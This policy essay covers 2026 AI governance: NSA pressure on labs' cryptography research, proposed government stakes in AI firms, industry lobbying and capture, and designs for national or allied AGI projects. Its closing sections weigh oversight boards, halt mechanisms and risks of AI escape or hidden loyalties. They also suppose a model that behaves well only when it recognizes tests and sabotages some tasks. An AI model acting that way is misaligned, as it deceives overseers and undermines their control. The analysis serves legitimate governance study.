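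University researchers were less cooperative. In 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned an engineering society that its members might violate arms export rules by presenting cryptographic research without a license. The agency said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman of Stanford, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, spoke at the society's conference anyway. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, he also presented his students' papers for them.

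In April 1978, on the NSA's advice, the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on an inexpensive voice scrambler by four inventors in Seattle. Anyone who broke an order risked two years in prison. Davida and his university protested publicly, and the government lifted his order within about two months and the other that fall. Meanwhile, the Justice Department advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas.

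The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981, a study group that included university representatives and an NSA official recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing them. The NSA could request changes but not impose them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part and the agency asked for few changes, but the scheme faded because professors could ignore it, keep their university jobs and gain a reputation from publishing.

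The NSA had more success restricting products. Because they had sales to lose, American companies obeyed export rules that kept them from selling strong encryption in most foreign markets until the government largely abandoned the limits in 2000.

### What the NSA wants now

AI labs are more like IBM than like Hellman, because only a few have models this capable and all of them have businesses to protect. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that Anthropic has held back its cryptography research since October and that Google's nearly stopped in November. OpenAI has paused too. All three acted at the NSA's informal request, so the agency got from them in months what it never got from the universities.

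The NSA is considering going further. It has shared proposals with the companies that would require security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry, let the agency see any significant findings first, and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI. Clearances would help keep out spies, but researchers who got them could also give up some of the freedom to publish that protected Hellman, at least for work that drew on classified information. People given access to such information sign agreements to keep it secret, and in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's book profits because he had broken his.

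*ה-NSA שוקלת הגבלות חסרות תקדים על מחקר מבוסס AI* (קאהאן, 2026) reports industry warnings that the restrictions would make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese labs. The joint statement makes a related argument, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The labs had already paused some of this work, so the passage reads like a polite objection.

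Secrecy can give time for an upgrade but is a poor substitute for one, because it helps only until someone else finds the same weakness. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each month that a hostile government does so. The chance that it will have happened by the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have moved their systems, would be about 30 percent (1 − 0.95⁷). By Britain's deadline at the end of 2030, it would be over 90 percent. The true monthly figure is unknown, but it may not be tiny, since two labs found weaknesses separately within a short period.

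A first look would also deepen the conflict between the NSA's defensive and offensive work. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it knows about. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the procedure favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. No public evidence shows that it did, but under the proposed rules people would have reason to ask a similar question about every later discovery.

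### Who pays for secrecy, and who pays for openness

A lab that takes on secret work for the state also has to recruit staff and sell products, and secrecy makes both harder. The government normally grants clearances only to US citizens, and a Top Secret clearance can take many months. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but a clearance rule would still exclude many of the people best able to do the work. A lab also can't choose on its own to hire only citizens, because federal law forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

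Foreign customers also lose. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery through classified channels, and the chief executive of Cloudflare, an American internet company, said his firm had received a briefing. A German bank without such contacts may have had to wait until December 2, although it depends on the same encryption. If foreign customers come to expect American labs to warn Washington months before anyone else, they have a reason to buy elsewhere.

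A lab that releases a model capable of finding such weaknesses collects the revenue, while hospitals and banks with old encryption bear most of the risk. Publishing an attack too early would also put them at risk. But vague warnings also do harm. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade that breaks important systems, and administrators who don't know which algorithm is weak cannot easily decide what to replace first.

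Having to pay for delays could make the state weigh some of these costs. The Invention Secrecy Act lets an inventor claim compensation for losses from a secrecy order, but an informal pause costs the NSA nothing, so the agency has little reason to end it quickly. A contract could set a monthly fee for delays, with a higher rate if the NSA wanted an extension.

### What investors may know

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, the same month it reportedly held back its cryptography research. A company selling shares must disclose facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Securities rules bar classified information from a prospectus and provide for an official statement explaining the omission, but they contain no clear exemption for private research that an agency has merely asked a company not to discuss.

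A pause in one area of research is probably too small to matter to Anthropic's investors. A secret government objection to its next flagship model would be much harder to leave out of disclosures to investors, because a large share of future revenue might depend on the launch. A general warning that officials "may" restrict releases might not suffice if they had already done so. US appeals courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had occurred.

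Secrecy also creates a temptation to trade on inside knowledge. Anyone who knew in November what the NSA would announce in December could have bet against bitcoin. There is no public evidence that anyone did, but a lab with secret findings would need to restrict its employees' trading in far more than its own shares.

### A separate classified unit

One remedy is to divide the company so that a small unit of cleared staff does the secret work on its own computers, while everyone else continues to publish, hire abroad and serve ordinary customers. Defense companies already use similar arrangements. BAE Systems, a British company, runs its American business through a subsidiary whose security agreement with the US government limits what the parent can learn.

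A classified unit works best when the secrets belong to the customer. Analysts can give a separate version of Claude their intelligence reports without exposing them to Anthropic's commercial staff. The cryptography findings are different because they came from general models, which the labs may want to sell. A classified unit can keep a proof secret, but the model can still find another. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models, and these may obstruct honest cryptographers too. In July, before the pause, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described new attacks on two algorithms, which let other researchers check the work and learn from it. Neither attack endangered systems in use.

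The wall would also keep useful knowledge from the engineers who secure the lab's products, much as foreign clearances may have kept Microsoft's headquarters from learning what its Israeli staff knew. And the unit would need some of the lab's best researchers, who might dislike work they can never publish. A lab could reduce both problems by rotating people through the unit and giving it a narrow task, such as confirming a suspected weakness and identifying the systems it affects.

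The government and the lab would still need a rule for releasing the unit's findings. They could agree to name the affected algorithm after, say, 90 days unless a panel voted for a delay. The panel should include NIST, the agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, and CISA, because the NSA and the lab have their own interests in the timing.

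## Government shares in AI companies and company influence over officials

A government could own part of a lab to gain more say over it or a share of its profits. On June 5, 2026, President Trump said he was talking to AI executives about the government acquiring "pieces" of their companies, according to NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring ‘Pieces’ of Major AI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a similar idea to Trump in early 2025. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* describes a plan under which companies would give up shares voluntarily and the government would use the returns for the public, perhaps by paying every household a dividend.

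Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill on June 18 that would take half the stock of AI companies through a one-time tax. Roll Call (2026) reports that the bill would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that it thought would harm the public. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend from the fund would pay every American more than $1,000.

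On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares, and that Altman wanted every leading American lab to contribute the same proportion. At OpenAI's March valuation, its 5 percent stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. If that stake paid a 5 percent annual dividend, each American would receive about $6 a year. Actual payments may be lower because the labs spend heavily on growth. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute expects no normal dividends "for a very long time" (quoted in Mueller 2026, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*).

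Most other companies were unenthusiastic. Mueller reports that executives at Microsoft and Meta rejected the idea in June, and Google had given no sign that it would take part. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), although a policy paper from the company had supported giving citizens investment accounts. The administration was divided over what to do with any shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in the children's savings plans called Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a national investment fund.

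Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered the government shares while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. The timing invites suspicion that the offer was meant to win approval. But Altman had been promoting the idea for more than a year, so he probably didn't invent it for that purpose.

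By early December, neither the government nor any lab had announced a deal. The Financial Times reported that a deal might require an act of Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). That may help Sanders, but his bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

### What a shareholder can see and decide

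A minority shareholder gets a share of the company's value and usually a vote, but learns little about its daily work. The US government acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 but received no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain records, such as board minutes. A government could not use this right to read a lab's training logs or security alerts.

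Even a board seat may not help a government much. The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI in 2023 could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it lacked information it needed to supervise him. Helen Toner, one of its members, later said that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and because OpenAI could not do without them, the board reversed its decision and Altman was back within five days.

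A government can instead negotiate a special share that gives it particular powers, however little of the company it owns.

| Shareholding | Size | What it gives the state |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% | Financial gains, but a vote that mostly follows the board |
| U.S. Steel | One special share with no claim on profits | One director and a veto over certain decisions, such as closing plants |
| ByteDance's main Chinese unit | 1% | One of three directors |
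| Sanders's bill (proposed) | 50% | Half the votes, which a public commission would cast |

The US government got its special share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when it let a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. That September, according to the Wall Street Journal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told U.S. Steel that the government would use its veto to stop the company from idling a plant in Illinois, and the company dropped the plan. This worked because anyone can see when a steel plant stops. A veto over releasing an AI model could work the same way, but a veto over dangerous internal use would help little if officials didn't know about that use.

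China has used small special shares for longer. In 2021, a company partly owned by a fund under China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao AI models. The purchase came with one of three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, an official. According to the Financial Times, Wu received a say over the unit's business strategy, investments and choice of top executives. State-backed investors hold a similar stake in a unit of the social media company Weibo, whose filings disclose that the stake carries a veto over some content decisions. In 2023, a state fund took 1 percent of a subsidiary of Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

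The Chinese state holds special shares in companies that build advanced AI, but the best-documented ones are in units that publish news and video. There is little public evidence that the directors appointed through these shares intervene in how models are trained. ByteDance has said that its state shareholder has no influence outside China. Other state investment in AI is more conventional. For example, funds backed by the city of Hangzhou invested in the AI developer Zhipu in 2025. The Chinese government has less need for special shares than the US government would, because its rules already require companies to submit many public AI services for a security assessment before launch.

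### Why an owner may regulate more gently

A safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent would cost a government with a 5 percent stake about $4.3 billion. Officials would see that loss immediately, but the accident the rule prevented would never appear in any accounts. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, quoted by NOTUS, warns that the government might hesitate to enforce safety rules for this reason. The Decoder points out that the stake would also give the government a reason to rescue the company in a crisis.

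The federal government already benefits when the labs make money, since it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. But it taxes every profitable company, so it loses little if customers move from one lab to another. A stake in OpenAI alone would give it a reason to favor OpenAI over a new competitor. Altman's proposal to collect the same share from every leading lab would reduce this problem, though the fund would still gain if regulation kept smaller rivals out.

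Evidence from other industries suggests that the worry is reasonable. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared public and private facilities under American clean air and drinking water laws and found that the public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalized. But governments owned those facilities outright, so a 5 percent stake might have a much smaller effect. Norway owns about two thirds of the oil company Equinor but gives safety regulation to a separate agency, which shows that a state can at least keep ownership and regulation apart.

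Sanders's commission would face the conflict on a much larger scale, because a 10 percent fall in a $7 trillion fund would erase $700 billion. He intends the commission to put the public first, and its members would not need to care about profits. But once the fund paid every citizen $1,000 a year, voters might punish politicians who let the dividend fall.

### Campaign money on both sides

Companies can also try to influence the people who oversee them. In the 2026 congressional elections, much of the AI industry's money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

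The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic gave $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Brad Carson, the former Army lawyer who commented on OpenAI's Pentagon contract, is one of the nonprofit's leaders. By late June, groups that favored safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

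The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in a June primary for Congress, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

In November, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

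Earlier results had looked much better. Of the first 26 Leading the Future candidates to face primaries, 25 won, according to CNBC. But a committee can achieve a high success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) shows that candidates backed by Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network, won all 74 races in which they were the favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculates that the AI networks put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races.

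Campaign spending can have an effect even when it fails to win elections. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill. If 100 legislators made that choice, the network would have paid about $81,000 for each. The deterrent effect is hard to measure because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to introduce. The November results may have weakened it by showing that the industry's opponents can win.

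### Lobbyists, investors and reservists

Lobbying costs much less than elections. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $26 million. These figures omit much of the work that might shape policy, such as funding research or lending engineers to an agency.

Some officials also have a personal financial interest in AI companies. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Federal law generally bars officials from handling matters that affect their own finances, but the White House had granted Sacks waivers. He denied any conflict of interest. His investments could have influenced him, but he may simply believe in light regulation. Either could also explain why he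 opposed government stakes in AI companies in June 2026, after leaving the post (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

People also move in both directions between labs and governments. Paul Christiano, who had led a safety research team at OpenAI, joined CAISI's predecessor in 2024 as its head of AI safety. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board the same year, four months after he retired as director of the NSA. Hiring someone like Christiano helps an agency know what to ask the labs. Moves like Nakasone's can also be useful, since labs need advice on security. Requiring officials to wait before joining a lab would reduce the risk of capture without stopping agencies from recruiting researchers.

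In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Reserve while they kept their industry jobs: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. They were to spend about 120 hours a year advising the Army on technology. The Army said they would not work on matters involving their own companies, but an adviser could still steer the Army toward the kind of product his company sells. OpenAI received a Pentagon agreement within weeks, but so did Anthropic, Google and xAI, which had no executives in the group, so the commissions probably do not explain OpenAI's agreement.

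### How to recognize capture

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials consider), 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and nine mentioned control over information. The interviews identify possible channels of influence, but they don't measure how often companies get the policies they want.

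Documents can provide more direct evidence of company influence. In 2023, TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials while they were drafting the AI Act. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk, and later drafts largely reflected this view. OpenAI's lobbying may have influenced those drafts, but Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, and some officials may already have held the same view.

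In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture. An investigator needs a defensible account of the public interest, evidence that policy shifted from it toward the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry deliberately caused much of the shift. If an official would have made the same decision without the industry's efforts, the two share a view. If the industry changed the official's mind with evidence that would also convince an informed person with nothing to gain, it persuaded the official. Capture is the better explanation when the decision depended on money, a job, or one-sided information that the official chose not to check.

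Donations alone are weak evidence of capture, since committees also support lawmakers who already agree with them. If 90 percent of captured lawmakers and 80 percent of those who sincerely agree with an industry receive money from it, a donation would raise the odds of capture only from 1:1 to 9:8. Dropping a long-held objection soon after a donation, without any new argument, would be much stronger evidence. If 20 percent of captured lawmakers and only 2 percent of sincere ones did this, the odds would rise from 1:1 to 10:1.

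The attempt to override state AI laws is a good test case. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules. Two months later, the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them.

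A single national law could serve the public by sparing small companies the cost of following many different state rules. The ten-year ban is harder to defend, because it would have removed state protections without creating federal ones. Companies clearly pushed for the ban, but the evidence that they caused it is much weaker. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a similar pause in 2024, and many Republicans opposed AI regulation before the industry's super PACs existed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, so the industry was not united. The Senate's vote is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry had captured Congress.

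Capture is more plausible in the White House. Sacks held AI investments while he promoted Trump's order, which gave him a role in drafting a national law. Still, Trump needed little persuading, since he had revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Drafts and emails could show whether companies wrote parts of the order and whether officials ignored objections from their own staff. Without such records, shared views explain most of what happened, and capture remains possible but unproven.

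Industry influence can also be defended, because officials who never spoke to the labs would write worse rules. The labs know the most about what their models can do and what a safeguard would cost. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help lawmakers who already agree with them, by supplying research and labor those lawmakers lack. This makes lobbying look less like bribery, but it also means the causes with the best-funded allies make the most progress.

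The government can reduce its dependence on labs by paying for its own expertise. In the spring of 2026, Altman urged Congress to fund AI testing rather than require government approval of models, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. Public funding would help officials check what labs tell them, as CAISI did when it tested Anthropic's new safeguards in June. But without the power to approve models, officials who found a serious problem would have to rely on other tools, such as export controls.

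## Proposed national AGI projects: who would control what

A government that bought 5 percent of OpenAI would leave the company's managers in charge. Some proposals go much further and would put the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work, into a single project that one or more governments direct.

No national AGI project exists yet. The closest American program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to connect the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, its supercomputers and its scientific data. According to Hamiltonian Journal, Trump's order calls the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." Its stated goal is more modest: to double scientific productivity within ten years, according to *The Industrialization of Research* (2026). The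 mission leaves the frontier labs in private hands.

### Labs as contractors

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give the companies' orders its highest priority. The commission did not specify who would own the model weights or decide when a model was ready. Despite the name, its plan looks more like ordinary defense contracting than the wartime program, in which the Army owned the factories. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such nuclear comparisons are leading AI policy astray.

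Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. In "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that no startup can handle superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He expects something like a joint venture between the government, the labs and the cloud companies, with the leading researchers working at a secure site. He compares the relationship to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Lockheed Martin's F-35 is a discouraging precedent, because the Pentagon pays for the program but lacks the technical data to replace the company as contractor.

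The government may not need a single project to get what it wants. *Soft Nationalization* distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it, and suggests that officials mostly want control over uses that affect national security. Consistent with this view, the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 without owning any shares in the company.

### A project under direct state control

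*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed design for a state-run project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. In her scenario, the government might use the Defense Production Act to reserve the necessary chips, which would stop private companies from training frontier models. Many of those companies' employees would join the project, some as contractors.

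Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to approve or block large training runs and the internal use of new models. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing it like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. The Energy Department can reject the nuclear board's recommendations, but the AGI project would have to obey its own board.

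The project's technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe for a particular use. They would do this before and after pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data), before staff used the model internally, and before the model gained access to any new system. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

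Much of the design is meant to get information to the board. Teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Any technical employee could halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague, who would be kept away from the model so that the model could not manipulate them. The employee might have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could appeal to a panel, anonymously if they wished. One team would audit the project's safety work, and another would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each step.

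Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects the project to need pauses. A government that created the project to beat China would find those pauses hard to accept.

### Sharing control with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading Western companies. The computers would be in the United States, and American agencies would guard them. The US government would make the decisions after consulting its partners, who would have no formal vote but could withdraw. How much influence this gives a partner depends on what it contributes. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, so its withdrawal would hurt the project far more than that of an ally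 that had supplied only money.

The partnership would begin with one model and decide every year or two whether to build a larger computing cluster. If the work went well, the partnership could buy most or all of the newest AI chips, leaving private labs unable to train frontier models on their own. Licensed companies and agencies in each country would adapt the partnership's models and sell access to them. Belfield ranks this design above private and purely national projects for safety and legitimacy. He ranks it second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. His main analogy is the F-35 program, although he acknowledges its overruns and delays.

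In *An international project to develop AGI* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes giving allies votes in a project modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. When Intelsat began in 1964, Comsat, a private company that the US Congress had created, managed the system and held 61 percent of the votes. The members had agreed that these terms were temporary, and the United States had accepted that its control would shrink. Permanent terms took effect in 1973 and limited any member to 40 percent of the votes.

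The AGI version would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would own the models through a new organization, which would hire one or more companies to develop them. Members would ban outside training runs above 10²⁷ calculations unless the organization approved. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire and when to deploy a model, would need two thirds. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them, so all nine voting together would have 67 percent, just enough to pass a major decision.

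These rules have a loophole that could let the United States make major decisions alone. Companies could buy some of the remaining shares but would get no votes. If they bought all of the 23 percent available to them and other new members, and the organization counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the vote. MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree, which would close the loophole, but his draft treaty omits this condition.

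Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to a switch that could shut down the data centers. Splitting the weights makes it harder for one country to steal or seize a stored copy. But the project must reassemble the weights to run the model, and whoever operates the computers may then be able to copy them.

Two differences between satellites and AGI also make Intelsat a less reassuring precedent. Intelsat's members could tell whether a satellite worked, but the members of an AGI project might not be able to tell whether a model was safe. And the United States could not use satellites to dominate the countries with which it had to renegotiate. MacAskill's draft would replace the temporary terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then, a country that controlled vastly superior AI might see no reason to give up its majority. MacAskill himself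 has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI behave as intended.

### Pre-training alone, and other recent designs

Another proposal is to centralize only pre-training. One closely watched body would train the basic models and test them for catastrophic risks. Several competing companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access. The body could not sell anything or lobby politicians, so it would have less opportunity to turn its technical lead into wealth or political power. But labs now get much of a model's ability from later stages of training. The body would need to do some of this later training itself to test its models properly and to make AI agents for its own research, so it would have very capable systems before anyone else.

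The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has led some writers to take full nationalization more seriously. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that nationalization becomes plausible when a lab and a military customer disagree about who sets the limits on a model's use. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control, but only if they fail financially. The government could then buy the weights and computers cheaply, but it might struggle to keep the researchers, since many receive much of their pay in shares that would have lost their value.

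*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes a frontier project run by middle powers without the United States. Governments would have to fund it jointly, because these countries' capital markets are too small and no single government could afford it. Leicht expects the United States to pressure the members, including over unrelated matters, and accepts that some readers will take his plan as proof that the idea cannot work.

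The philosopher Nick Bostrom would keep development in a private company and let investors around the world buy shares. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he argues that this compares well with the Manhattan Project and Intelsat models, especially if AGI is only a few years away. It would also be easier to set up than a treaty organization.

| Design | Owner of the weights | Who approves training and release | Employer of the researchers | Who inspects | Who can leave | Commercial products |
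|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 commission's program | Left open | Left open | Presumably the labs | Left open | Labs, once their contracts end | Presumably continue |
| Aschenbrenner's joint venture | Left open | The government, in effect | Mostly the labs | Left open | Labs in theory, but under heavy pressure to stay | Little detail |
| Direct state control | Presumably the state | An expert board | The state and its contractors | Internal auditors and risk monitors | Individual staff | Private frontier training stops |
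| Allied partnership | Presumably the partnership | The US government, after consulting partners | Mostly partner companies | US agencies for security, perhaps an international agency | Allies and companies | Licensed firms sell adapted models |
| Intelsat model | The international organization | Members, by weighted vote | The hired company | Left open | No withdrawal clause | Members may transfer the rights to companies |
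| Pre-training body | The body | Left open | The body and private firms | Outside monitors | Firms | Firms compete to sell them |

### One project or several

The main argument for a single project is that competing labs have less time for safety. A lab that pauses for three months may lose customers to a rival, while a single Western project would face only foreign competitors. A single project could also use the government's best security. Barnett and Scher list seven ways a US project could fail, including losing its lead to China and an authoritarian seizure of power. Even so, they note that slowing or halting American development might be simpler once such a project existed, because the government would have fewer developers to coordinate.

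Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed such arguments in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively concluded that centralization would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor and would work closely with the president. A small group could more easily give its models a secret loyalty, a hidden bias toward the group's interests, because fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose it. The government could write rules against such abuses, but a project that became powerful enough might ignore them. Competing companies have to keep selling their best models to stay in business, which spreads the benefits more reliably than a rule would.

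Hadshar and Davidson also doubt the benefits of a single project. Pooling American chips might increase the lead over China and leave more time for caution later, but China might respond by pooling its own. Leaders who had justified the project as a race would find it politically difficult to pause. A single project would probably have better security than separate labs, but it would also attract more serious attacks. It might employ more people than the labs it replaced, which would give spies more targets.

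Critics reply that a thief needs to succeed only once. Suppose spies have a 20 percent chance of stealing the weights from a single project but a 10 percent chance at each of three labs. If the labs' defenses are independent, the chance that at least one loses its weights is about 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). The same reasoning applies to accidents. If each of six projects has a 5 percent chance of building an AI that escapes human control, the chance of at least one escape is about 26 percent (1 − 0.95⁶).

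Supporters of having several projects argue that each one is another attempt to find a safe method, and that one lab with strong evidence of danger could change how the others behave. These benefits require labs to share what they learn, but a lab may not want to share a commercially valuable safety method. A middle position is that two projects would be better than either one or six.

Events in 2026 give some support to Hadshar and Davidson. Amazon's researchers reported the jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5, and each lab that found weaknesses in cryptography had to consider that a competitor might report them first. A single project would lose these checks. Under direct state control, no company could do as Anthropic did and refuse a use of its model, and employees who objected could only protest or resign.

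Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues instead that several democracies should lead the project. If AGI quickly produced much more capable systems, the first project to build it might become more powerful than any government. Nobody has tested whether company boards can control political power of that kind, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. If several democracies led the project, the others could resist if one became authoritarian. This is a good reason to prefer many governments to one, but MacAskill's version gives a single member most of the votes, so its protection depends on which decisions count as major.

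### What officials would still not know

Nationalizing a lab would turn its employees into state employees or contractors, but would not make officials better at judging their work. The government owned the nuclear weapons laboratories and factories and still missed serious problems there.

Each design leaves officials dependent on what others know. In the commission's program and Aschenbrenner's joint venture, the companies keep the expertise, and officials learn what their contracts let them ask for. Under direct state control, the board depends on the teams that train the models. In Belfield's partnership, American officials would rely on the companies, and allies would rely on what American officials told them. A pre-training body would know how it had trained a model, and the companies would know how customers used it, so an inspector would need records from both.

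A single project could make the problem worse. It would hire many of the people who can judge a frontier model, leaving fewer to serve on the board or criticize the project from outside. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members from CAISI and independent groups such as METR, but these are small. Inspectors would also have no frontier model from a rival lab to help them search the project's records.

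### When officials doubt a safety report

Suppose a lab team reports that a new model is safe to do AI research inside the project with little supervision. The model completed 300 test tasks without sabotaging any of them. Officials worry that it behaved well only because it recognized the tests. Even if it did not recognize them, a model that sabotaged 1 percent of its tasks would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 tests (0.99³⁰⁰). If the project gave that model 50,000 tasks a week, it would sabotage about 500 of them each week.

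Under direct state control, the model could not start work without the board's approval. The team would present its safety case, and separate risk monitors would give their own estimate. If the board had five members and required a two-thirds majority, the team would need four votes, so two skeptics could stop it. The team would have to supply evidence that the model was safe, rather than the skeptics having to prove it was dangerous, which helps officials who know less than the team. The skeptics could demand the training records and ask for new tests that looked like ordinary work. An engineer who thought the original tests were weak could raise the problem through an anonymous representative.

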